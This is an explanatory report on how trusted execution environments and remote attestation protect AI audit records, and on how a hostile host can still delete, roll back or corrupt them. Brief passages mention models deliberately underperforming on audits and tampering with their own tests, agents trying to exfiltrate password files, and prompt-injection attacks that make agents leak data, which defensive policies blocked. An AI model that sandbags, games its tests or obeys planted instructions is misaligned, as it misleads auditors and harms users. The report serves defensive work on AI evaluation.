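# What confidential computing protects, and how a host can still delete or withhold AI audit records

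## What is confidential computing, and which kinds of protection are at stake?

Confidential computing is a way of running software on a computer whose owner should be unable to read or alter the data being processed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines it as protecting data in use by running the computation in an attested, hardware-based trusted execution environment. The usual setting is a rented machine in a cloud company's data centre, but the definition also covers office servers, phones and graphics processors.

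Data is in one of three states. It is at rest when stored on a disk, in transit when crossing a network, and in use when held in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption protects the first two well, because the owner can encrypt data with a secret key before storing or sending it, and anyone who copies it without the key can't read it. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily needs unencrypted data to do arithmetic. A program therefore decrypts its data into memory, where it is exposed to any software with more privilege than the program. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on encrypted data directly, but the Consortium rates its speed as low, and on its own it gives no assurance that the machine did the right calculation.

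On a rented machine, a lot of software has more privilege than the customer's own. One example is the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines for different customers and runs beneath all of them. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that the cloud company can read the memory of customers' virtual machines without restriction, however well customers encrypt their disks and connections. In this report, "host" means whoever controls the physical machine, its hypervisor, its storage and its network.

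### An audit on someone else's machine

Suppose a developer has trained a large AI model, and an outside auditor wants to test it for dangerous behaviour. They run the test on a machine owned by a cloud company, the host. The developer does not want the host or the auditor to steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which in practice are the model. The auditor wants to prevent the developer from seeing the test questions early or changing the scores afterwards. The processor maker takes no part in the audit, but the other three parties rely on keys it put into the chip.

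The fifth party, which might be a regulator, a court or a second auditor, wants to know two years later what the test found. It needs the audit record to still exist, unaltered and readable. The record consists of the test transcripts, the scores, a hash of the model's weights and an attestation report (hashes and attestation are explained below). Sometimes the developer owns the machine, so the party with the most to lose from a bad result also runs the disks that hold the record.

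### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor and its memory that other software on the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing the data inside, from adding to, removing or altering that data, and from tampering with the code. Outsiders include the hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware.

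Most TEEs do this with memory encryption. According to ANSSI, the chip reads encrypted data from main memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. It processes the plain data inside the TEE, then encrypts the result before writing it back to memory, so a host that dumps the machine's memory gets ciphertext. The keys stay in the hardware, where no software can access them, whatever its privilege level.

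Keeping a virtual machine's memory secret was not enough to protect it. AMD's 2017 server chips introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which kept that memory confidential, and an extension did the same for the processor's registers. But a hypervisor that cannot read a block of memory may still be able to replace it with an old copy, or make two addresses point to the same block. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk for Linux security developers, lists both among the attacks a malicious hypervisor can try. AMD added integrity protection in the SEV-SNP version, on chips from 2021.

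TEEs for remote work come in two main forms. The older one is the process enclave, which Intel popularized with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A programmer puts the sensitive part of an application in the enclave and leaves the rest outside to deal with the operating system. The protected part is small enough for a person to review, but splitting an existing application is laborious. Enclaves have also been slow on memory-intensive work and have lacked support for graphics processors, a serious limitation for AI.

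The newer form is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA provide CVMs. Existing software runs inside a CVM without changes, and each CVM has its own temporary encryption key. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which presents a storage system from the Technical University of Munich, describes CVMs as the dominant model for confidential computing in the cloud. The audit in the running example would most naturally use one.

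Enclaves and CVMs differ in the size of their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software where a single bug could undo the security of the whole system. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the host's operating system and hypervisor, which confidential computing removes. ANSSI divides the rest between the manufacturer (the chip and its firmware) and the user (the code inside the TEE). The user's share may be one small program in an enclave, but in a CVM it is an entire operating system plus the application. ANSSI adds that cloud companies often supply some of that software, such as the firmware for the earliest stage of booting. The actual trusted computing base is therefore often larger than the one shown on the diagram.

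### Hashes and remote attestation

None of this helps an auditor who can't tell whether the TEE is there. Bursell, the Consortium's executive director, gives an example in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. You ask an operator you distrust to run your program in a TEE, and he tells you he has done so, but you can't rely on his word because you don't trust him.

Remote attestation replaces his word with a signed report from the hardware, and it depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash of the weights therefore identifies which model the auditor tested without revealing the weights, but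 it can't be used to recover them if the file is lost.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, Powell's account of attestation runs roughly as follows, with the parties of the example filled in.

1. The host loads the CVM's starting contents into memory, page by page. A separate security processor on the chip folds each page into a running hash:

   $$D_i = \mathrm{Hash}(D_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{page}_i \,\|\, \text{metadata}_i)$$

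   where the bars mean "joined end to end". The last value, the launch digest, depends on every page and on their order. An untrusted host can do the loading because any page it alters changes the digest.
2. The auditor sends a random number as a challenge. The program in the CVM creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks for a report. It may put 64 bytes of its own choosing into that report, enough for a hash of the challenge and the public key together.
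3. The chip signs the report, which holds the launch digest, the firmware versions, the machine's security settings and those 64 bytes. The signing key comes from a secret unique to the chip, mixed with the firmware version numbers, so a chip reporting different firmware signs with a different key.
4. The auditor follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to AMD's published root certificate. An intact chain means that a genuine AMD chip made the signature. *SNPGuard* (2024), a set of open-source tools for this job, notes that newer firmware can sign with an alternative key that identifies a particular cloud provider.
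5. The auditor compares the digest with the value the correct program ought to give. The firmware has to be recent enough, and the challenge has to be the one just sent; otherwise the host could be replaying a report from last month.
6. Only now does anyone hand over a secret, encrypted so that only the holder of the private key from step 2 can read it.

The last step is the developer's reason for going through the process. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, describes nearly the same case, in which a manufacturer keeps a machine-learning model encrypted on a device and releases the decryption key only to a protected environment that has passed attestation. In the RFC's terms, the CVM is the Attester, the processor maker is an Endorser, whoever checks the report is the Verifier, and whoever acts on the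 outcome is the Relying Party. One organisation may hold several roles, as the auditor does here. The exchange need not be slow, since Sommer and colleagues measured about 188 milliseconds from end to end in their own system.

A report of this kind describes the machine only at the moment the chip signed the report. A later reader can't send a challenge to a machine that has long since moved on to other customers, and has to work from the report that the auditor kept. The launch digest also covers only what was in memory at the start, but a virtual machine boots in stages, so the later stages have to be measured too. In the usual method, which Red Hat's *Confidential computing primer* describes, each stage hashes the next before starting it, beginning from a small root that everyone trusts. If one stage skips this check, the report provides no evidence about the stages after it. A digest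 also identifies a program without measuring its quality, so a badly written test program passes attestation as easily as a good one.

### Authenticated encryption and sealing

Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a record that has to last two years must be written to a disk, and the disk belongs to the host. In the Linux kernel documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists the exchange of data between a CVM and its devices as a separate attack route. The host handles all of this data and can attack its secrecy, integrity or freshness.

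The standard defence against tampering is authenticated encryption, which scrambles the data with a secret key and computes a short tag from the data and the key. Anyone decrypting the data first recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the result doesn't match the stored tag. Nobody can produce a valid tag for altered data without the key, so flipping a single bit of a stored score makes the record fail this check. Some disk encryption leaves out the tag, so an attacker who can't read the data may still be able to damage it undetected.

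The same problem then applies to the key. If the program keeps the key only in memory, it is lost at the next restart, and if the program writes it to disk unencrypted, the host can read it. Sealing solves this by encrypting data so that only a particular machine, or a particular attested program, can decrypt it later. In Intel's SGX, the chip derives the sealing key from the enclave's identity and from secrets fixed in the processor during manufacture, one of which Intel does not know (Intel, 2016). After a restart, the same enclave on the same chip can derive the same key again, so nobody has to store it.

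The developer of an enclave has to choose which programs count as "the same enclave" and can therefore unseal its data. If an audit record is sealed to a hash of the exact code, no other program can open it, including the next version of the same program, so a routine update can lock the auditor out of the auditor's own data. Sealing the record to the company that signed the code lets later versions open it, along with anything else the company signs. Whoever holds the signing key can then write a new program that opens the record and rewrites it. Under either policy, according to Intel's *Video Series* on SGX, only the system that sealed the data can unseal it, so the record could become unreadable when a cloud server is replaced.

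CVMs usually work differently. In Sommer and colleagues' design, the virtual machine generates a new key pair at each boot and puts the public key in its attestation report. The user checks the report, then sends the disk key encrypted with that public key. After a restart or a move to other hardware, the new instance must pass attestation before it receives the disk key again. ANSSI expects arrangements like this, with a trusted third party holding the keys, to be more common in the cloud because they let workloads move between physical machines. However, the key service adds a second point of failure. If it is down or has closed permanently, the encrypted record can't be read.

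### Five ways for one record to fail

Say the auditor ran 500 test conversations and the model gave dangerous help in 37 of them.

Confidentiality means nobody without permission can read the data. It fails if an employee of the host copies the transcripts and passes the auditor's unpublished questions to the developer, who trains the next model to answer exactly those questions well.

Integrity means that data changed without permission does not pass as genuine. It fails if someone changes the 37 to a 3 and a later reader believes it. The host can always alter data on its own disk, so the integrity of a stored record depends on the reader detecting the change.

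Freshness means that the data returned is the latest version, and an encryption tag does not guarantee it. Suppose the auditor saved the record on Monday, after 300 conversations and 4 failures, and again on Friday with the full results. If the host then serves Monday's copy, every tag is still valid because that copy is genuine. Sommer and colleagues include a reverted audit log among their examples of stale data.

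Availability means that people entitled to the data can get it when they need it. It fails when a reader asks for a record and gets an error message, or an encrypted file without the key.

Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded. If the test program logged only the conversations that ran to the end, and another 60 crashed halfway, the record would be misleading even though every file was present, current and unaltered.

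A TEE most directly protects confidentiality and integrity, since the Confidential Computing Consortium's three requirements are versions of those two. Protection of freshness varies by product, and the Consortium counts rollback among the "grey areas" that some vendors cover and others don't. TEE makers exclude availability from their threat models. Completeness depends mostly on how the recording program was written and on whether all the testing went through it.

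### What there is to protect

An audit record is one kind of AI artifact, a stored product of building, running or testing an AI system. These artifacts differ greatly in size. Sommer and colleagues put model weights at gigabytes to terabytes. Software writes weights once and afterwards only reads them, as it does with checkpoints, the snapshots of weights that a developer saves during training. Audit trails run from kilobytes to megabytes, and software only adds to the end of them and seldom reads them back. Evaluation transcripts and AI agent logs are also append-only and seldom read, though the logs of an agent that works for days could well exceed the quoted sizes.

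In the same group's measurements, a common form of disk encryption with integrity checks cut reading speed by 37% inside a CVM and by 56% in an ordinary virtual machine. That slowdown is noticeable when loading a terabyte of weights but hardly matters for a few megabytes of scores and transcripts.

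## How can a trusted execution environment protect the record of an AI audit?

In the running example, the developer has to keep the weights secret from the auditor, who has to keep the questions secret from the developer. Sending the questions through the developer's ordinary online service would reveal them in plain text, and the developer might then train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. The usual safeguards are contracts and promises not to log the questions, but the auditor cannot check whether anyone kept them.

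Cryptography alone could keep both secrets, but it is very slow. One system based on homomorphic encryption produces about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services. If the 500 answers in the audit averaged 250 tokens, that system would need about a week to produce them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A TEE avoids most of this slowdown because it works on unencrypted data, but everyone has to be willing to trust the chip's maker.

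### One audit from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for almost exactly this situation. Applied to the parties in the example, it works as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions. A separate program, which will load the model and run the test, is public, so the developer can inspect it too.
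2. The host starts the public program in a TEE. The program generates a key pair and puts the public key in an attestation report.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. Each then encrypts their own files so that only this program can decrypt them. The developer uploads the weights, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The host carries both uploads but sees only ciphertext.
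4. The program decrypts the files and opens a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the TEE, where the test code puts the questions to the model. The developer and the auditor haven't seen each other's files, and either could have hidden something hostile in them. The sandbox stops such code from interfering with the rest of the program.
5. The program hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, and the hardware signs these hashes together with the result.
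6. The program publishes the result and the signed report in a transparency log, a public list of entries that anyone can consult. It then shuts down, and whatever was in its memory is gone.

The signature in step 5 is what turns a test result into evidence. A SEV-SNP report has room for only 64 bytes of the program's choosing, so on that hardware the program would have to fold everything into one hash:

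$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{questions}} \,\|\, h_{\text{code}} \,\|\, h_{\text{transcripts}} \,\|\, \text{scores} \,\|\, \text{challenge})$$

The chip signs $d$ along with the program's launch digest. If someone later changes the 37 failures to 3, the reader will compute a different $d$ and the signature check will fail.

Including the scores in the hash matters because otherwise anyone could replace them without invalidating the signature. Schnabl and colleagues write that their attestation binds the model and the test to the result, but the pseudocode in their appendix passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing step. If an engineer copied that pseudocode literally, the signature would be genuine but would not cover the score.

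Their protocol also releases only one aggregate result, but the audit record in the example includes the transcripts, which would disappear in step 6 unless the program exported them first. The program could encrypt them to a key that the auditor holds and give the ciphertext to the host to store. A reader could then use the hash $h_{\text{transcripts}}$ to confirm that the score came from these conversations.

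With that addition, the parties end up knowing the following.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The scores, and which public program ran | The questions and transcripts |
| Auditor | The scores, the transcripts and the hash of the weights | The weights |
| Host | When the TEE ran, and the size of the encrypted files | The weights, questions and transcripts |
| Later reader | The scores, the hashes and the signed report | The weights, and the questions unless the auditor reveals them |

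### Keys and program builds

Weights are large, so a developer would normally store them encrypted near the machine and send only the key at the time of the test. A key service releases the key only after attestation, as with the disk key of a CVM. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), describes this arrangement in detail but includes no experiment.

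The developer has to decide where to put that key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the cloud company, or a thief who took over the developer's administrator account, could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and get the attestation checks right. The key can also stay inside a TEE permanently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on weight security as requiring this for models that need protection from state-backed thieves, but it is hard to do in a TEE that has no permanent storage.

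Both sides also need to know which program the launch digest corresponds to. Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles the program could secretly add a function that copies out the weights. The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore an identical digest. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

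Someone reading the record two years later can use the same method to check the chip maker's signature, rebuild the program and compare the digests. The source code, compiler and libraries therefore have to be kept along with the audit record. If the auditor is by then willing to disclose the questions, the reader can hash them and check whether they were the ones used in the test. If a court orders the developer to hand over the weights, the same comparison shows whether they are from the tested model or the developer has substituted one that behaves better. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court, after an accident, that the model driving it had passed an audit.

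### What it cost without a graphics processor

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a feature of Amazon's cloud that isolates a small virtual machine. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. To fit it into memory, they quantized it, meaning they stored each weight with fewer bits (about 4). They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke toxic answers).

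| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%. The price doubled because the protected version needed a larger rented machine, part of which has to stay outside the TEE. Not using a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models, had by far the biggest effect. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of running on a GPU, but that ratio matches the processor without a TEE. The same prices give a ratio of about 48 with the TEE.

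At these speeds, 500 answers of 250 tokens would take about 19 hours in the TEE and ten minutes on the GPU. They would cost about $7 instead of 15 cents, a large increase but still a trivial sum for an audit. The delay would matter more, and running a much larger model this way would be impractical. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

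The choice of hardware also changes who has to be trusted. Here Amazon both runs the cloud and makes the TEE, so an auditor who distrusts the host gains less than with a chip from an independent manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' TEEs so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This strengthens the evidence but makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

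### Extending the protection to a GPU

A CVM protects the main processor's memory, but a GPU has its own memory, where the hypervisor can still read model weights (Bodea, Misono et al., *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect data on the GPU. One is to attach an ordinary GPU to the CVM so that nothing else on the machine can reach it. They call this "not airtight" because data travels between the chips unencrypted. The other is to use a confidential GPU, which has its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100.

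The H100 GPU blocks outside access to its memory in hardware and has an attestation key that Nvidia burned in at the factory. Before sending the GPU any data, the program in the CVM requests a signed report and checks the GPU's identity, firmware version and support for confidential computing. The CVM and the GPU then authenticate each other with certificates, establish a session key and encrypt everything that passes between them. After that, the GPU rejects requests from anywhere else, including the host.

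A remote auditor needs evidence about both chips. In Bodea and colleagues' system, the CVM puts a hash of the GPU's report into its own report, along with the auditor's challenge and the hash of a fresh public key. The auditor receives both reports and can confirm that they belong together, so the host can't pair a genuine CVM with an unprotected GPU.

These features don't protect the connection from the auditor's own computer. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that a Stanford group built to protect that whole route because no ready-made code existed.

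Confidential computing slows a model far less on a GPU than on CPUs alone. Bodea and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 GPU and found that confidential mode changed the rate of output by less than 3%, although the wait for the first token rose from about 23 to 31 milliseconds. Slides from the software company Nutanix list a slowdown of 0–7% for steady work with large models and 45–70% for work labeled "load-heavy". An audit that loads one model and then holds 500 conversations with it is closer to steady work.

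Model size is a more serious limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, while the H100 that Trask and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model must therefore be split across at least a dozen GPUs, and Nutanix lists the fast links between GPUs of the H100's generation as unprotected. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of GPUs as their next milestone. Other makers' chips may lack confidential computing altogether. After an October 2025 workshop, elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter, that Google's own AI chips did not yet support it.

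### A test with real secrets on both sides

Llama's weights are public, so the Cambridge prototype had no secret model to protect. An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, used GPT-2, which had long been public, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues instead tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a CVM with Intel TDX and one H100 in Google's cloud. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, was the evaluator. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private set of questions on the same model.

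In the setup used by Trask and colleagues, the code is secret too, because a developer may not want to reveal how its model runs and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades. But neither side should approve hidden code that might send its data out of the TEE. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The TEE runs the code only after both sides have approved it.

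The team couldn't do this fully with Gemini, because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering. Some code therefore stayed closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the operating system inside the CVM, and the project relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Google was therefore the developer, the host and part of the checking process. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test and make the software work, but much weaker evidence that an auditor would be safe from a developer determined to cheat.

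The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and the paper gives no timings from the pilot. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review, which took more effort than the hardware.

The pilot also left less evidence to check later than the Cambridge protocol would. Its attestation gives both sides assurance before they upload anything. AVERI staff graded the model's answers, so the grades didn't come from an attested program. The paper also doesn't describe a signature that ties the final result to hashes of the weights and the questions. A regulator asking about this test in two years would depend largely on the records Google and AVERI had kept and on their word that those records were accurate.

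### Recording what an agent does

Some audits concern AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web services, file systems or payment accounts. The auditor needs to know what the agent did, so a transcript of its text isn't enough. Bodea and colleagues built Omega for this purpose, and it runs many agents inside one CVM and the model on an H100.

In Omega's design, an agent has no direct access to the network or the disk. It sends each request to a supervising program, which checks the request against a written policy and carries it out or refuses it. The supervisor logs the request and the decision, along with the agent's start and end, its calls to the model and its final result. The agent can't edit this log because the supervisor keeps it in memory that the agent can't reach. If an agent tried to email a password file and was refused, the log would contain the attempt.

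When a task ends, Omega hashes the user's input, the policy and the result. It combines these hashes with earlier measurements of the model, the agent's code and the platform, then adds the user's challenge to make one attestation report. The user gets this report with the result and the relevant part of the log. Measuring from scratch takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse those measurements, so each further task adds only about 0.2 seconds.

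Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against planted instructions that told an agent to leak data or misuse a tool. These attacks succeeded about 98% of the time without a policy and never with a policy, although in one of the five categories the defence was to ask the user for permission. They wrote each policy with the matching attack in mind, so an unanticipated attack might succeed more often.

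The prototype lacked two parts of the design: the hardware barrier that separates the agents from the supervisor, and the measured boot of the whole system. Without the barrier, the tests could not show that the design keeps a hostile agent from reaching the log. The team proved mathematically that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system produced the result, but the proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly.

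### Denial of service and storage in the four designs

A denial-of-service attack stops a system from working, for instance by switching it off or blocking its network traffic. A host can do either without special skill. The four designs treat this threat, and the long-term storage of the TEE's output, as follows.

| Design | Denial of service | Keeping the output |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Excluded from the threat model | Results go into a public log; nothing on who runs it or for how long |
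| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Not mentioned as a threat; they note that cloud administration tools can shut services down | Not covered |
| Trask and colleagues | Not discussed as a threat; whoever launches the TEE can turn it off | Not covered; the TEE is decommissioned after the run |
| Bodea and colleagues | Excluded, and the proof leaves out availability | The log sits encrypted on untrusted storage; nothing on second copies or retention |

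Bodea and colleagues reasonably leave availability out of their proof, because the attacker they model can drop any message and so can always deny service. All four teams claim to protect only secrecy and correctness. If the host in the example cut the power after conversation 499, or deleted the encrypted transcripts the following week, the auditor would lose the record even though every guarantee in the four papers still held.

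Some measures that protect secrets also make a record easier to lose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose model weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs it. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but anyone who wants to re-examine the tested model in two years will need a surviving copy of the weights and someone to turn the key service back on.

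### What attestation does not show

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it receives. Small choices in that code can change a score substantially. In the Cambridge prototype, MMLU accuracy was 51.4% when answers the program couldn't parse counted as wrong, and 57.4% when the program left them out. The test code also skipped any prompt too long for the model's input limit. A TEE would sign either score, and the signature wouldn't show which is fairer. A reader has to examine the code and the questions to judge that, and even a careful test can mislead if the model deliberately performs below its ability.

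Trask and colleagues speculate that a TEE could help stop models from tampering with their own tests, because any change to the test software would make its hash differ from the attested one and halt the machine. This would require measuring the software during the run, but a launch digest covers only its state at launch.

A signed result also doesn't show that the public is using the model the auditor tested. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this with a protocol in which the developer also runs the public service inside a TEE. The TEE compares the hash of the served model's weights with the hash in the audit report and stops the service if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. This works only if the developer agrees to run the service this way, which an audit alone can't compel.

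Even an exact match covers only the weights. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent, which also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator writes) and access to tools. The same weights can behave quite differently with another prompt. Quantization causes a related problem, because the auditor may test a compressed copy while the public uses the full model. Schnabl and colleagues use the TEE to compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike. On MMLU, their compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points below the full version on a GPU, partly because of other differences in the set-up.

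Finally, readers can't tell from a genuine report whether the developer withheld others. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. A developer could do the same with attested audits, and every signature would be valid. It could also gain a few points by repeating the audit on the same model and publishing only the best run. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three processor set-ups and got MMLU scores of 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, a spread they attribute to randomness in how the model picks its words.

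## How far does that protection hold against a hostile host?

Every audit described so far depends on the host being unable to get inside the TEE. ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker, and processor makers promise different protection against each.

A tenant is another customer on the same physical machine. A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee of the cloud company, controls the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software. A physical attacker can open the server and reach its memory and wiring. The fourth attacker is the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who can copy the private keys stored in the chip. ANSSI also counts anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier as part of this group, which would include some governments.

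| Attacker | What the chip makers claim | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Each CVM is isolated and has its own memory key | Many side channels (explained below) |
| Malicious administrator | The CVM's memory stays secret and intact even under a hostile hypervisor | Many side channels, and shutting the machine down |
| Physical attacker | No complete protection | Physical attacks in general |
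| Manufacturer or supply chain | Nothing; the design assumes they are honest | Everything |

Chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what confidential computing protects against. ANSSI points out that cloud companies still often sell it as being as safe as a machine in the customer's own building, which would require protection from physical attacks. This matters for an audit because the host company owns the machine and has physical access to it, while a single rogue employee may have only an administrator's access.

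### ANSSI's assessment

ANSSI's October 2025 paper recommends turning on CVMs wherever a cloud provider offers them. They make it harder for other tenants to spy on a customer and for an administrator to read memory directly. But the paper finds that they are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. Customers who face that threat should choose a provider they trust or run dedicated hardware in a place they control.

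The paper draws on published research rather than new experiments, and its main argument is that researchers have regularly broken these protections in the ten years since they appeared. Nobody has certified them either. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has no profile for secure remote execution, so no laboratory has tested SEV-SNP, TDX or CCA against one.

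ANSSI also objects to the attestation available on the cloud offerings of the time. An auditor needs evidence about every stage of a CVM's start-up, and ANSSI calls getting it "impossible" on those offerings. Cloud companies often didn't let customers inspect the first firmware that runs in the CVM. Some didn't let customers sign their own operating system kernel, the core that the firmware loads next. The checks usually stopped once the kernel was running, before the customer's own program started. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code that the attestation report doesn't cover.

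### Cloud offerings since October 2025

The large clouds have become somewhat more open. Still, Practical CoCo's *Platform Baselines* (2026), an online guide with no named author, finds that none of them combines attestation directly from the chip with an unbroken chain of measurements from firmware to application. The table follows the guide's comparison and adds a check that Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes.

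| Offering | What a customer can check | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Intel TDX | The exact firmware file, which Google signs and lets customers download | Firmware without published source, and Google's closed hypervisor at launch |
| Microsoft, Intel TDX | The source code of the layer that handles attestation | That Microsoft built the running version from that source |
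| Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's signature | A closed layer that handles every attestation request |
| Amazon, AMD SEV-SNP | The firmware, which anyone can rebuild from source | Closed tools that change the operating system without any measurement |
| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's signature | Amazon, for the whole chain |

Microsoft presents the open-source layer, called OpenHCL, as a step towards letting customers verify its claims. *Feature status of clouds*, a guide from Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, still lists Azure's firmware as something customers must trust until Microsoft provides reproducible builds. Practical CoCo is the only source for the entry on Amazon's SEV-SNP machines. If it is correct, Amazon's firmware is the most transparent of the three, but there is a break directly above it.

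VPSBG (2026), a smaller hosting company, describes a service that goes further, letting customers rebuild the firmware themselves and including both the firmware and the customer's own kernel image in the launch measurement. This comes close to what ANSSI asked for, though the description is the company's own. An auditor can therefore probably get a fuller attestation today than in 2025, but may have to use a smaller cloud provider or rent a whole physical server.

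### Attacks that need only software

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and run a short routine called a handler. The hypervisor delivers interrupts to every virtual machine it runs, including a confidential virtual machine (CVM). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) summarises two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, in which a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts that the CVM doesn't expect. The CVM's own handlers then corrupt its data or change the course of its program. The attacker needs only control of the hypervisor and doesn't have to break the memory encryption. Whoever prepares the CVM's operating system has to harden it against these interrupts, and ANSSI warns that an ordinary kernel isn't ready for this because its designers assumed they could trust the hardware.

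Shen and Qin also describe a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it is running on. The host supplies these tables, which can contain small programs, and the launch measurement does not cover them. A malicious host could use them to run its own code inside the CVM's kernel. The launch digest could then be correct even if that code had changed the audit's failure count from 37 to 3 before the chip signed the result.

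Other flaws are in the processor makers' own work, and the makers can usually fix them. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes one that AMD published in October 2025. The flaw let an administrator write to the table that records which CVM owns each page of memory, which could damage a CVM's integrity on three generations of AMD server chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another flaw, which let an administrator redirect some of the chip's internal traffic on certain newer products and could also damage integrity. AMD has released or scheduled updates for the routing flaw. It has also released fixes for a flaw that let a hypervisor corrupt a CVM's stack pointer, which tracks where a running program stores its working data.

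An auditor can check for some of these fixes. After researchers found that AMD's chips accepted improperly signed microcode (the lowest-level instructions inside a processor), AMD made its fix visible in the attestation report, so an auditor can require recent firmware during a live audit. But a record from two years ago still lists the firmware used then, which may since have turned out to have a serious flaw that nobody knew about on the day of the test.

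Side channels are harder to fix. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret from its effects, such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) concerns a malicious hypervisor that spies on a CVM through features meant to allocate cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers this outside its threat model and advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory access don't depend on secrets. AMD repeated the advice in *TDXRay* (2026), its response to research on side channels in Intel's TDX. Cryptographic programmers often follow this advice, but an auditor can't expect the code that runs a large language model to do so.

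### Physical attacks on memory

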